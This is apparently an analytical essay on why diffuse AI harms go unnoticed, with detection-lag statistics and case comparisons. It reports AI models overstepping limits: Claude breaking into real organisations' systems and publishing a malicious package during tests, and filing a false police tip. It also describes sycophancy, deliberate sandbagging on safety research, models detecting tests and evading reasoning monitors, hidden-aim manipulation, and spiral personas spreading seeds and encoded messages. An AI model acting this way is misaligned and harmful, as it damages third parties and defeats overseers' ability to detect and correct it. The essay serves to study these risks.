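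The count could also be too high, and this may be the bigger weakness, because a few careless answers can greatly inflate the count of something this rare. If 1% of the readers had wrongly reported a case, because they were joking or thinking of a friend who talks about AI too much, they would account for 42 of the 77. A few readers reported more than one case, when chance alone would predict about one such reader in the whole sample. Cases may cluster in certain social circles, or some readers may have applied the term loosely.

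Alexander's readers are also richer, better educated and more interested in AI than most people. He offers his figure of 1 in 8,000 only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it is good enough for that. It does not confirm Vanderbilt's similar rate, because it covers the friends and families of blog readers for about a year and includes people who never saw a doctor, while Vanderbilt's covers only psychiatric patients, over a longer period. The two sources do support the conclusion that noticeable cases are rare and that cases with no warning signs are much rarer.

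On his strict estimate, such cases would also be hard to find in the overall numbers. If 3% of people have a psychotic episode over about 60 years of life, a city of a million has roughly 500 first episodes a year. Chatbots would add 10. The square-root rule requires 67 extra cases, so reaching the detection limit would take a year of pooled records from about 45 million people, even if the base rate were known exactly. If the base rate were typically off by more than about 0.7%, no amount of pooling would be enough.

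### A small shift in everyone's opinions

Now suppose chatbots make nobody ill but move the average user slightly towards one side of a political question. There are no patients to count, so the natural way to measure the shift is an opinion poll. The inputs here are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any real chatbot.

Say that support for a policy rises from 50% to 51%, and a pollster questions one random sample before the change and another after it. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't (5% significance). With *n* people in each poll, the random error in the difference between them is typically √(0.5 ÷ *n*). To meet both conditions, the change has to be 2.8 times that error, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. So

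*n* = 0.5 × (2.8 ÷ 0.01)² = 39,200.

She needs about 39,000 people in each poll. With 1,000 people, a common size for a national poll, she could reliably detect only changes of 6.3 points or more.

Repeated polls do better. Suppose opinion drifts by 0.1 points a month and somebody polls 1,000 people every month. Each poll has a typical error of about 1.58 points. If the pollster fits a straight line through *n* monthly results, the error in its slope is 1.58 × √(12 ÷ *n*³), which shrinks fast as the months go by. The drift becomes detectable when it is 2.8 times that error:

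*n*³ = 12 × (2.8 × 1.58 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 23,500, so *n* ≈ 29 months.

By then opinion has moved 2.9 points. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) gives an equivalent formula for measurements such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation, in which the waiting time grows as the ratio of noise to trend raised to the power 2/3. It uses a 90% chance of detection, which would make the wait about 32 months here.

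The calculation assumes that opinion would otherwise have stayed put. Real opinion moves with wars, prices and elections. Suppose it also takes a random step each month, typically of 0.5 points, and starts the next month from wherever it ended up. After *n* months this wandering has typically carried it 0.5 × √*n* points from where it began, while the drift has carried it 0.1 × *n*. The drift is detectable when

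0.1 × *n* = 2.8 × 0.5 × √*n*, so √*n* = 14 and *n* = 196 months.

That is more than 16 years, and opinion has shifted by 19.6 points. Polling error, which this leaves out, would add a little more.

| Drift per month | Months to detect, steady opinion | Shift by then | Months to detect, wandering opinion | Shift by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 18 | 3.6 points | 49 | 9.8 points |
| 0.1 points | 29 | 2.9 points | 196 | 19.6 points |
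| 0.05 points | 46 | 2.3 points | 785 | 39 points |

When opinion is otherwise steady, a slower drift takes longer to detect but moves opinion less before someone detects it. Polling errors are independent from month to month, so they average out, and each extra month of polls makes the estimated trend more precise. Halving the rate of drift lengthens the wait by only about 60%, so the total shift by then is smaller.

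Wandering opinion behaves the opposite way, because last month's random step is still there this month, so the noise builds up along with the drift. The accumulated drift eventually outgrows the noise, but the ratio between them rises only with the square root of time. If the drift is half as fast, it takes four times as long to detect, and by then the accumulated shift is twice as large. Polling more people, or polling them every day, barely helps, because it only measures the wandering more precisely. Investors have the same trouble estimating a share's average return, even with decades of daily prices.

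Real opinion is probably somewhere in between, since it wanders but on many questions also tends to come back. Noise that partly carries over from month to month lengthens the wait, though not drastically. In one example from Weatherhead and colleagues, a correlation of 0.5 between one month's noise and the next raises the time needed from 16.3 years to 23.4. Sudden jumps, such as from a volcanic eruption or a new instrument, can lengthen the wait by another 50% or more. An election or a reworded question could have the same effect on a series of polls.

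The figure of 196 months is therefore close to a worst case. It also depends on the pollster having no comparison group. Much of the wandering would also affect people who don't use the chatbot, so comparing users with non-users could remove most of it. She would need some comparison anyway, because she can't tell from a trend in the polls what caused it.

### How a small slant can grow

Even a drift as small as 0.1 points a month may matter, because people also influence each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied what might happen when AI edits the messages people send each other, as LinkedIn's tool for improving posts did for more than two years.

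They first measured whether the editing has a slant. They gave nine language models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy, and asked the models to write social media posts based on them while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers, programs trained on texts labelled for or against each topic, then scored the original and new versions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

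Even so, when Google's Gemma 3 improved posts from Twitter, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The main analysis left out any post that changed sides, so the shift didn't come from turning opponents into supporters. Other companies' models mostly leaned the same way, so biases may not cancel out when people use different chatbots.

The slant of a model's edits was also only moderately correlated (0.41) with the opinions it gave when asked. On atheism, the models' answers were favourable, but their edits tended to shift posts against it. Someone who checked for bias by asking a chatbot its views could therefore miss the slant in its edits or get its direction wrong.

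To work out the long-run effect, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person has an original opinion, *x*(0), and a stubbornness, λ, between 0 and 1. At every step they update:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of their contacts' opinions, as edited by the AI.

In the simplest version, the AI pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point, ν. An opinion *x* comes out as *m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × ν, where *m* is close to 1 if the editing is light. With this formula in the update rule, the AI behaves like one more contact whom everyone shares and whose opinion never changes. The paper calls this contact an "invisible neighbor".

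Here is a small example with made-up numbers. Everyone starts at 0.40, slightly against some proposal. Stubbornness is 0.2, the AI's fixed point is 0.80, and *m* is 0.9, so each edit moves an opinion a tenth of the way there. A post that would have expressed 0.40 now expresses 0.44. After one round, people's opinions are

0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.432.

In the next round people start from an opinion of 0.432 instead of 0.40, and the AI edits their posts upwards too. Opinion goes to 0.455, then 0.472, and settles at about 0.514. An edit that moved each post by 0.04 has moved the population by 0.114, nearly three times as much, and people who were slightly against the proposal are now slightly for it.

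When everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the multiplier is

(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

With the numbers above, the multiplier is 0.8 ÷ 0.28, or 2.9. It depends heavily on how stubborn people are. If λ were 0.6, the multiplier would be about 0.6, and the population would move less than a single edited post does. The process also stops by itself, because people keep giving some weight to their original views.

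Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the slant they had measured in Gemma. When 60% of users had AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the initial bias. The effect was largest when people weren't stubborn, opinion was almost evenly divided, and the AI's slant favored the minority view.

Nobody has observed this multiplication outside a simulation. The slant in the editing was measured, but by classifiers, and human readers might judge the posts differently. The rest assumes that people accept the edits, that their contacts take the edited post as the writer's real view, and that those contacts then change their minds at the rate set in the model. The model's steps also don't correspond to days or months, so it can't be used to estimate how much time a pollster would have to detect the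 effect. It does make it plausible that an effect too small to find in any one conversation could become large enough to matter.

It can be far easier to find a bias in what a system writes than to find its effect on the public, provided somebody thinks to test for that particular bias. X, formerly Twitter, has a button that users can press to have the chatbot Grok explain a post. In the same research, Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each. Grok's statements supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. The researchers traced most of the difference to a single line in X's instructions, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". A user who pressed the button once would see three statements, far too few to reveal a slant. The researchers collected 1,170, which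 was enough, and much cheaper than polling 78,000 people.

### Extreme cases and shifts in the average

Chatbot delusions are extreme cases, each with an identifiable victim and usually a relative or doctor who can see that something is wrong. A shift in average opinion may have no identifiable victims, and it may not even be a harm.

In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six leading chatbots or, as a control, chatted about travel. The policy conversations lasted about 10 minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. Across the 65 proposals, the average shifts tended to resemble those from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues before answering again. Many people would call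 that kind of influence education. Hewitt and colleagues caution that a similar result doesn't imply a similar process, and unlike the deliberative polls, the chatbots didn't bring people's views closer together. But a pollster who found such a shift could not tell from its size alone whether anything had gone wrong.

A small shift in a population's average can sometimes be detected at the extremes. Suppose that susceptibility to strange beliefs follows a bell curve and that chatbots raise everyone's susceptibility by a tenth of a standard deviation, which hardly anybody would notice in themselves. The share of people more than three standard deviations above the old average would rise from 0.135% to 0.187%. That is about 500 more people per million, some of whom would presumably end up in hospital. The delusions of 2025 might be the visible extreme of a broader shift like this, though no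 study has shown that they are.

Political opinions have extremes as well, but they don't usually put people in hospital. If a chatbot moved support for a policy from 50% to 51% among 100 million voters, there would be a million more supporters. Most of them could give sensible reasons for their view, and no one, including the supporters themselves, could say which of them would have changed their minds anyway.

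## Comparing diffuse influence with other AI failures

AI harms with no identifiable victims can be noticed within days or go unnoticed for months. Two such cases came to light over the same weekend in April 2025. An OpenAI update that made its chatbot flatter users reached hundreds of millions of people, and the company began to fix it within three days. Researchers at the University of Zurich had been using AI-written comments to argue with people in a single Reddit forum for four months, and nobody there had found out.

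Something other than diffuseness must explain the difference. Adding other kinds of failure to the comparison, and timing them all from onset to recognition, could help identify it. For a one-off event such as a break-in, recognition means the moment when someone able to act on it understood that an AI system was responsible.

### The April 2025 update

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the update arrived, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem. Most of the flattering replies did no obvious harm, and someone who got too much praise for a business plan had little to report. Even so, VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread user complaints about excessive flattery, including replies that supported outright delusions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. OpenAI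 had previously instructed it to "match the user's vibe" and now instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", according to If Anyone Builds It.

None of OpenAI's tests before the launch measured flattery. In its longer account, OpenAI says the model did well on prepared questions about maths, coding and general chat. The safety tests that could block a launch checked mostly for harm by malicious users, but a model can flatter users who mean no harm. Some of the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

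OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing them with everyone else. It measured thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. Flattery can improve all of these, at least for a while, so the test gave a misleading result even though it had a good comparison group.

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and barely announced it. Users noticed because the change reached everyone within two days, and because regular users knew how ChatGPT had talked the week before. They could also copy ChatGPT's responses from their screens and show them to other people.

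The number of users probably helped too. Suppose one user in 10,000 is annoyed enough to complain in public. A trial with 50,000 people would produce five complaints, which are easy to dismiss, while 500 million users would produce 50,000. A problem that each affected user can see is easier to notice when it affects more people.

But users were reacting more to a sudden increase in flattery than to flattery itself. OpenAI withdrew the April version within days, but the March version it restored was also sycophantic, and it stayed in place until August without an outcry big enough to remove it. The April version flattered people more, which may explain part of the difference, but people had also got used to the March version.

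The three days are also the time it took to recognise a behaviour. Nobody yet knew whether it was hurting anyone, which took much longer to find out with delusions.

### The Reddit experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply persuasive can award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich researchers replied to 1,061 posts through AI-powered accounts, according to their draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

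Language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post. Another model chose between them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes, because an instant reply might have looked suspicious. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. A researcher read every reply to check that it wasn't harmful.

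The accounts made 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some used invented personal histories in their arguments. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and another claimed to have been a surrogate mother.

The personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, against about 3% for human commenters. That comparison may overstate how persuasive the AI was, because the researchers excluded every post that somebody later deleted, leaving only 478. A delta is also easy to award and doesn't prove that anyone's opinion was still changed a week later.

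The researchers reported that users never suggested that AI might have written the comments. All the evidence was public, but the researchers had spread it over 34 accounts, with an average of about 52 comments and four deltas each. Anyone who looked up one of these accounts would have seen a fairly good debater and thanks from the people it had influenced most.

Reddit's spam filters did better than its readers. They shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata, meaning Reddit hid their posts from other people without telling the account holder. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the company had detected "many of these fake accounts", as quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. But he also said neither Reddit nor the moderators had known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal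 Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The filters had caught most of the accounts individually, but nobody had linked them to each other.

The researchers eventually disclosed the experiment themselves, writing to the moderators in March 2025, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes how the moderators complained to the university and told the forum on Saturday 26 April.

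The true detection lag is therefore unknown. It was at least four months, and a group that did not plan to confess could have continued for longer. However, 1,783 comments are very few for such a busy forum, and a campaign big enough to shift its general opinion would have left more evidence. The comments also argued openly for a position, which should have made them easier to spot than covert steering, where the user may not realise that anyone is arguing at all.

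### Break-ins and a false police tip

A break-in is a concentrated failure, with a specific place, time and victim. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, Claude had to find a piece of text hidden on a practice network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

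In one test described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour.

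The earliest of these incidents took place in April, but Anthropic didn't learn of it for about three months, even though it had complete transcripts all along. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found all three break-ins by the next day.

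In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a fourth break-in that its earlier search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out about seven months before, in January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. It found no other case as serious.

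A search this large is feasible because a break-in leaves something definite to search for, such as a web address, whereas a conversation that encouraged somebody slightly too much leaves nothing comparable.

Working out what kind of failure had occurred took longer still. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had explained away good evidence that their targets were real, and it regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Anthropic's checks before release had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe.

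The false police tip is an even simpler event. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself had taken more than two months to discover it. As on Reddit, the problem had been treated as spam without anyone learning its cause.

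These events may have gone unnoticed partly because they did so little damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the improper form submissions and several other kinds of overreach, describes their real-world impact as minimal. If Claude had shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would have noticed at once, though it might have taken longer to learn that an AI was responsible. People notice a distinct event quickly if it hurts someone who can tell they have been hurt.

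A concentrated failure can also be detected quickly if someone has built a monitor for it. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since added a program that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. The next break-in of this kind could be discovered in minutes, while the earlier one, which was just as concentrated, took seven months to discover.

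### Worse work on safety research

A model could also do diffuse harm inside an AI company by deliberately doing slightly worse work than it could on AI safety research. In 2026, Anthropic listed this "diffuse sandbagging on safety research" among eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, according to the news site SOFX.

Suppose researchers give a model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completes 10% of the graded items when the work is described as safety research and 16% when it is described as capability research.

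This model would be losing more than a third of its output on safety work, and the loss would be very hard to see in any one task. It fails 90% of the safety items but also 84% of the others, so a single failure is only 1.07 times as likely under the safety description. With the same standards as for the opinion polls (80% power and 5% significance), telling the two rates apart takes about

(2.8 ÷ 0.06)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) ≈ 489

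graded items under each description. It would take more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A researcher who used the model only for safety work could reasonably decide that the work was hard.

A company could easily run a test of that size, but someone would first have to suspect a problem and write the matched tasks, because ordinary use of the model provides no comparison. The company could not tell from the result whether the model was holding back on purpose or the wording of the instructions had confused it.

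### What shortened the delay

The table puts the April update, the Reddit experiment and Anthropic's incidents beside the delusions, in rough order of how long recognition took.

| Case | Trace it left | Who could have seen it | How it came to light | Onset to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 update (diffuse) | Flattering replies | Every user, and OpenAI | Users complained while OpenAI was checking feedback | 3 days |

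| False police tip (concentrated) | One form, marked as spam | Police and Anthropic | Anthropic discovered it | More than 2 months |
| Break-ins during tests (concentrated) | Complete transcripts | Anthropic, its testing partner and the victims | Another company's disclosure prompted a search | About 3 months for the April incident, 7 for the January one |
| Reddit experiment (diffuse) | 1,783 public comments | Anyone on the forum | The researchers confessed | More than 4 months |
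| Chatbot delusions (diffuse) | Chat logs and medical notes | Families, doctors and OpenAI | Relatives compared stories on Reddit | About 11 months (range 1 to 29) |

Diffuse cases had some of the shortest and some of the longest delays, so diffuseness alone is a poor guide to how long discovery takes. All five cases left a record, so having a record can't explain the differences either. A record does make the search quick once somebody begins it. Anthropic went months without looking, then found the first three break-ins in about a day.

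A sudden start helped people notice a problem only when they had something to compare it with. The April update was sudden, and users could compare it with the old ChatGPT they remembered. The break-ins were just as sudden, but they happened inside thousands of test runs that nobody was reading. When a change is gradual, somebody has to create the comparison deliberately, for example with matched tasks.

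Harm is discovered sooner when victims know they are victims and can find each other. The families of people with delusions knew something was wrong but took a long time to find each other. Two of the hacked organisations didn't know they had been hacked, and the Reddit users thought they had had a good argument.

The cases differed most in whether anyone was looking for the harm. Most of the delay in the concentrated cases also happened because nobody was looking, which counts against the view that diffuse harm is uniquely hard to see. Much of the apparent difficulty of seeing harm in the delusion cases could have been inattention too, since OpenAI had the logs.

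Five cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors with any precision, and they aren't a fair sample. The table leaves out failures that nobody has noticed, which presumably include more of the kinds that are hardest to notice. The companies involved also supplied many of the dates. The table is therefore better evidence that a factor can matter than of how much it matters.

Even so, it supports a narrower version of the original claim. People get very little warning of a harm when it starts slowly, when its victims don't know they are victims, and when there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Diffuseness makes each of these conditions more likely, but the April update was diffuse and met none of them. The delusions started slowly and had no comparison group, and the victims' relatives ended the delay in discovering them. Relatives would not do this for a slow shift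 in political opinion, and it is hard to say what would reveal it instead.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue for a similar view in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, without new data. They think the most neglected failures look plausible, are spread across many parts of a system, build up over time, and weaken people's ability to catch errors. The last trait may deserve the most attention, because a failure that has it delays its own detection. An example would be a model that did worse work on safety research, since some of that research helps people find out when models misbehave.

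### A system that waits for its chance

In every case in the table, the misbehaviour had begun and left traces before anyone recognised it. A misaligned system might instead behave well until it could succeed at something its developers would have stopped. This delayed misbehaviour is the strongest candidate, other than diffuse influence, for the failure that gives the least warning, because there may be no harm to find until the system acts.

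People need time to correct a problem after they recognise it, and the detection lag doesn't measure that time. If a slow drift in public opinion would become irreversible after ten years and people notice it after three, they have seven years left to correct it. If an AI system would take a day to gain irreversible control of something vital and people notice after an hour, the detection lag is much shorter, but they have only 23 hours left.

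Watching for longer also does little to reveal a model that is waiting for an opportunity, whereas a pollster with enough monthly results will eventually see a drift. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is waiting, and the model then passes 1,000 safety tests. If a waiting model would have passed them all too, the chance is still 5%.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model often detects when someone is evaluating or monitoring it. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its own tests much less useful. In its safety overview, OpenAI also reports that Astra could evade monitors that read its written reasoning, though mostly in tests that instructed it to try. OpenAI found Astra less likely overall to break security and safety rules than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is mildly reassuring, but a model that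 detects tests could produce the same result without being any safer.

A system can recognise a test without having bad intentions, just as students know when they are sitting an exam. Delayed misbehaviour is also difficult, because the system has to have a goal its developers don't share, hide it in every test, and judge correctly when it can succeed. Even if it had only a one in 1,000 chance of giving itself away in each test, and the tests were independent, it would have a 99.3% chance of doing so at least once in 5,000 tests. Weaker models with the same tendency would probably also try too early and fail visibly.

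The 2026 incidents contain slips of roughly this sort, but people and programs easily explained them away. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the booby-trapped package, wrote early on that doing so on the real internet would not be okay, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran new monitors on the transcript, those that read the model's reasoning accepted this explanation and raised no alarm. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterward, it was also more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

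Anthropic found no sign in any of its four break-ins that a model was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task or trying to evade oversight. None of the cases in the table involves delayed misbehaviour, but a system that did delay its misbehaviour would probably give less warning than any diffuse harm. Slow influence without visible victims is a less extreme scenario that requires far fewer assumptions. The Reddit experiment came close to it using models already on sale in 2024, which had no known hidden goals.

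## Adjusting for systems that are more capable or misaligned

Current chatbots often push users towards one answer without saying that they favour it, although experiments have produced conflicting results on how much this changes people's minds. A more capable or misaligned system could be harder to catch, but investigators now have better ways to look for such influence than families and doctors had in 2025.

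### Models' own positions in their advice

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions with no correct answer. Fifty questions were on each of public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette and software engineering, and another 20 were on how far people should trust AI. The researchers first made each model pick a side six times per question, and treated the side it usually picked as its position. This position describes the model's behaviour and doesn't imply that it believes anything.

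They then raised the same questions in new conversations. Sometimes they asked for the best argument for a given side. Sometimes they wrote as a user who leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking through either the general question or a decision the user had to make. Two other AI models scored every reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that backed the first model's own position.

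Each question therefore gave one score for users who agreed with the model and one for users who disagreed. Pradhan and colleagues combined them into two measures:

own influence = (score with agreeing user + score with disagreeing user) ÷ 2

ask influence = (score with agreeing user − score with disagreeing user) ÷ 2

Own influence is how far the replies lean towards the model's position, regardless of who is asking. Ask influence is how far they follow the user. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 picked the view that it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. One reply to a user who agreed scored 1.5 and one to a user who disagreed scored 2, which gives an own influence of 1.75 and an ask influence of −0.25. Both replies looked even-handed, but both pushed the user towards the model's view.

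When the researchers requested an argument for either side, all six models supplied it at almost full strength. Ask influence averaged 3.87 out of 4. The models differed widely when a user wanted help thinking. The first three columns of figures below cover general questions about public policy, and the last covers general questions on every topic.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict | Critical replies that disclosed the model's own view |
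|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly reinforced the user's political views, while Grok was much more likely to push its own. Sonnet and Muse usually took no position, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. All six models pushed their own positions more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy questions.

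About 31% of replies to general questions criticised the user's position one-sidedly, and 85% of those replies didn't disclose that the model had its own view. This criticism was more common when users disagreed with the model (46% of replies) than when they agreed (16%).

The 85% figure depends on a strict definition of disclosure. Grok usually gives a plain verdict (for example, that governments should not cancel student debt at scale) but hardly ever calls it its own opinion. Readers can still see which side the answer supports, so "covert" is a poor description of this behaviour. Leaving Grok out lowers the figure only to about 80%, though. A bigger weakness is that AI models did all the scoring, and nobody has checked their scores against human judgements. The researchers also tested only one English wording for each type of request, and no long conversations.

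Pradhan and colleagues then studied the internals of the three models whose weights (the numbers that make up the network) are public. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the values a network computes partway through its work whether the user's view matched the model's position. Ministral follows users' political views almost perfectly, so its replies gave almost no sign of its own position. But that position was measurable inside the network, where the probe was right 88% of the time on policy questions, against a baseline of 53%.

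### Effects on users' opinions

Slanted replies matter more if they persuade people. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported or opposed proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For most proposals, participants talked to a chatbot for three minutes before answering. The researchers used the most liberal and most conservative models they had found on each topic. They told some chatbots to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic.

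The models that weren't told to persuade had no detectable effect, with an estimated shift of 0.2 percentage points away from the model's side. Instructing a model to argue raised its effect by 10.6 points. This is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot with a political lean doesn't convert people in a single short conversation.

The study doesn't rule out a small effect, however. Its confidence interval for ordinary conversation runs up to an odds ratio of 1.17, or about 1.4 percentage points if it converts at the same rate as the study's other results. A shift in support from 50% to 51% is within that range. People also talk to chatbots for far longer than three minutes, and Hewitt and colleagues found changes of opinion after conversations of about 10 minutes.

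Instructions given to a model can influence users who don't know about them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in the US and UK to seek everyday advice from GPT-4o about topics such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, or helpful. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people moved towards harmful choices about money and emotional problems when an AI had a hidden aim of manipulating them.

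In Shen and colleagues' experiment, ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in either direction across all conversations, including those without a hidden aim. The median change was close to zero. Some of the movement was presumably ordinary wavering that would have happened if people had thought about the question on their own. The researchers took the second rating straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how much of any change lasted.

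Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated how long political persuasion by a chatbot lasts in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. When the researchers contacted people from one experiment a month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

They also estimated how persuasion grows with a model's size. Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points to an effect that was already about 10.6 points for leading models. Training specifically for persuasion mattered more, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same size but different later training differed by 3.5 points.

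So a more capable model isn't necessarily much more persuasive, and what its developer trains it to do probably matters more. But the newest models in those experiments date from spring 2025, and it would be risky to extend the trend to systems that can plan over months or run thousands of conversations towards one goal.

### AI-assisted writing

A model can also change how people present their opinions to others. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes five studies of this. In the largest, 1,501 British writers each gave their views on three political proposals as a rating, a list of reasons and a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of those inputs, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

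Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred it said that it expressed their opinion better. But to 10,017 readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. They also made writers seem better educated and richer.

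Most writers disliked the idea of AI making their views seem more extreme. In a second study, Röttger and colleagues warned some writers about this before they edited the paragraph and again before they chose between the versions. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the text or preferred it.

The researchers had more success when they changed the AI's output. They had the model write several paragraphs and used two other models to pick the one likely to distort the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But it also made the writers seem less clear and confident, and the share who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. A company that fixed the problem this way would make its product less popular.

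In the last two studies, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more with small sums of real money, and AI-assisted paragraphs changed readers' views by 1.4 points more than human ones. Both effects were larger for paragraphs with more distortion. A distortion that persuades readers can also spread from them to other people, so a small slant could grow in a network.

### Spiral personas

The influence in these experiments lasted minutes, but *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes influence that went on for months. Lopez read through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts to find out what chatbots were getting people with AI psychosis to do. Many belonged to people who weren't psychotic but had "awakened" a character in ChatGPT, usually in GPT-4o. These characters kept returning to the same themes, especially spirals, so Lopez called them spiral personas.

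The personas encouraged users to take on projects. Users posted "seeds", prompts designed to produce similar personas in other people's chats, and saved "spores", files that could recreate a particular persona later or in another company's model. They started subreddits and websites, published manifestos written by the AI, and campaigned for AI rights. Some manifestos were explicitly meant to get into the training data of future models. Some users passed messages between two personas, and in one exchange the personas switched to an encoding that people can't read without a decoder.

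Lopez found almost none of this before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, soon after the late-March update to GPT-4o. The essay appeared in September, so detection took about eight months from the first cases, or five from the surge. It could have taken longer if the users had kept quiet, but they posted constantly, often with alchemical symbols that made their accounts easy to recognise. A search of public posts can't show how many people had similar relationships in private, or how common harm was among them.

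Readers disagreed with Lopez about the word "parasitic". Lopez argued that it fit because most of these personas fed users' false beliefs and got them to spread more personas, as a parasite uses its host, whether or not anything intended this. One commenter replied that the users might have acted out of misguided altruism, believing they were helping sentient beings in trouble. Similarly, an account of Christianity that treated it only as a text that copies itself, and ignored what Christians believe, would explain very little.

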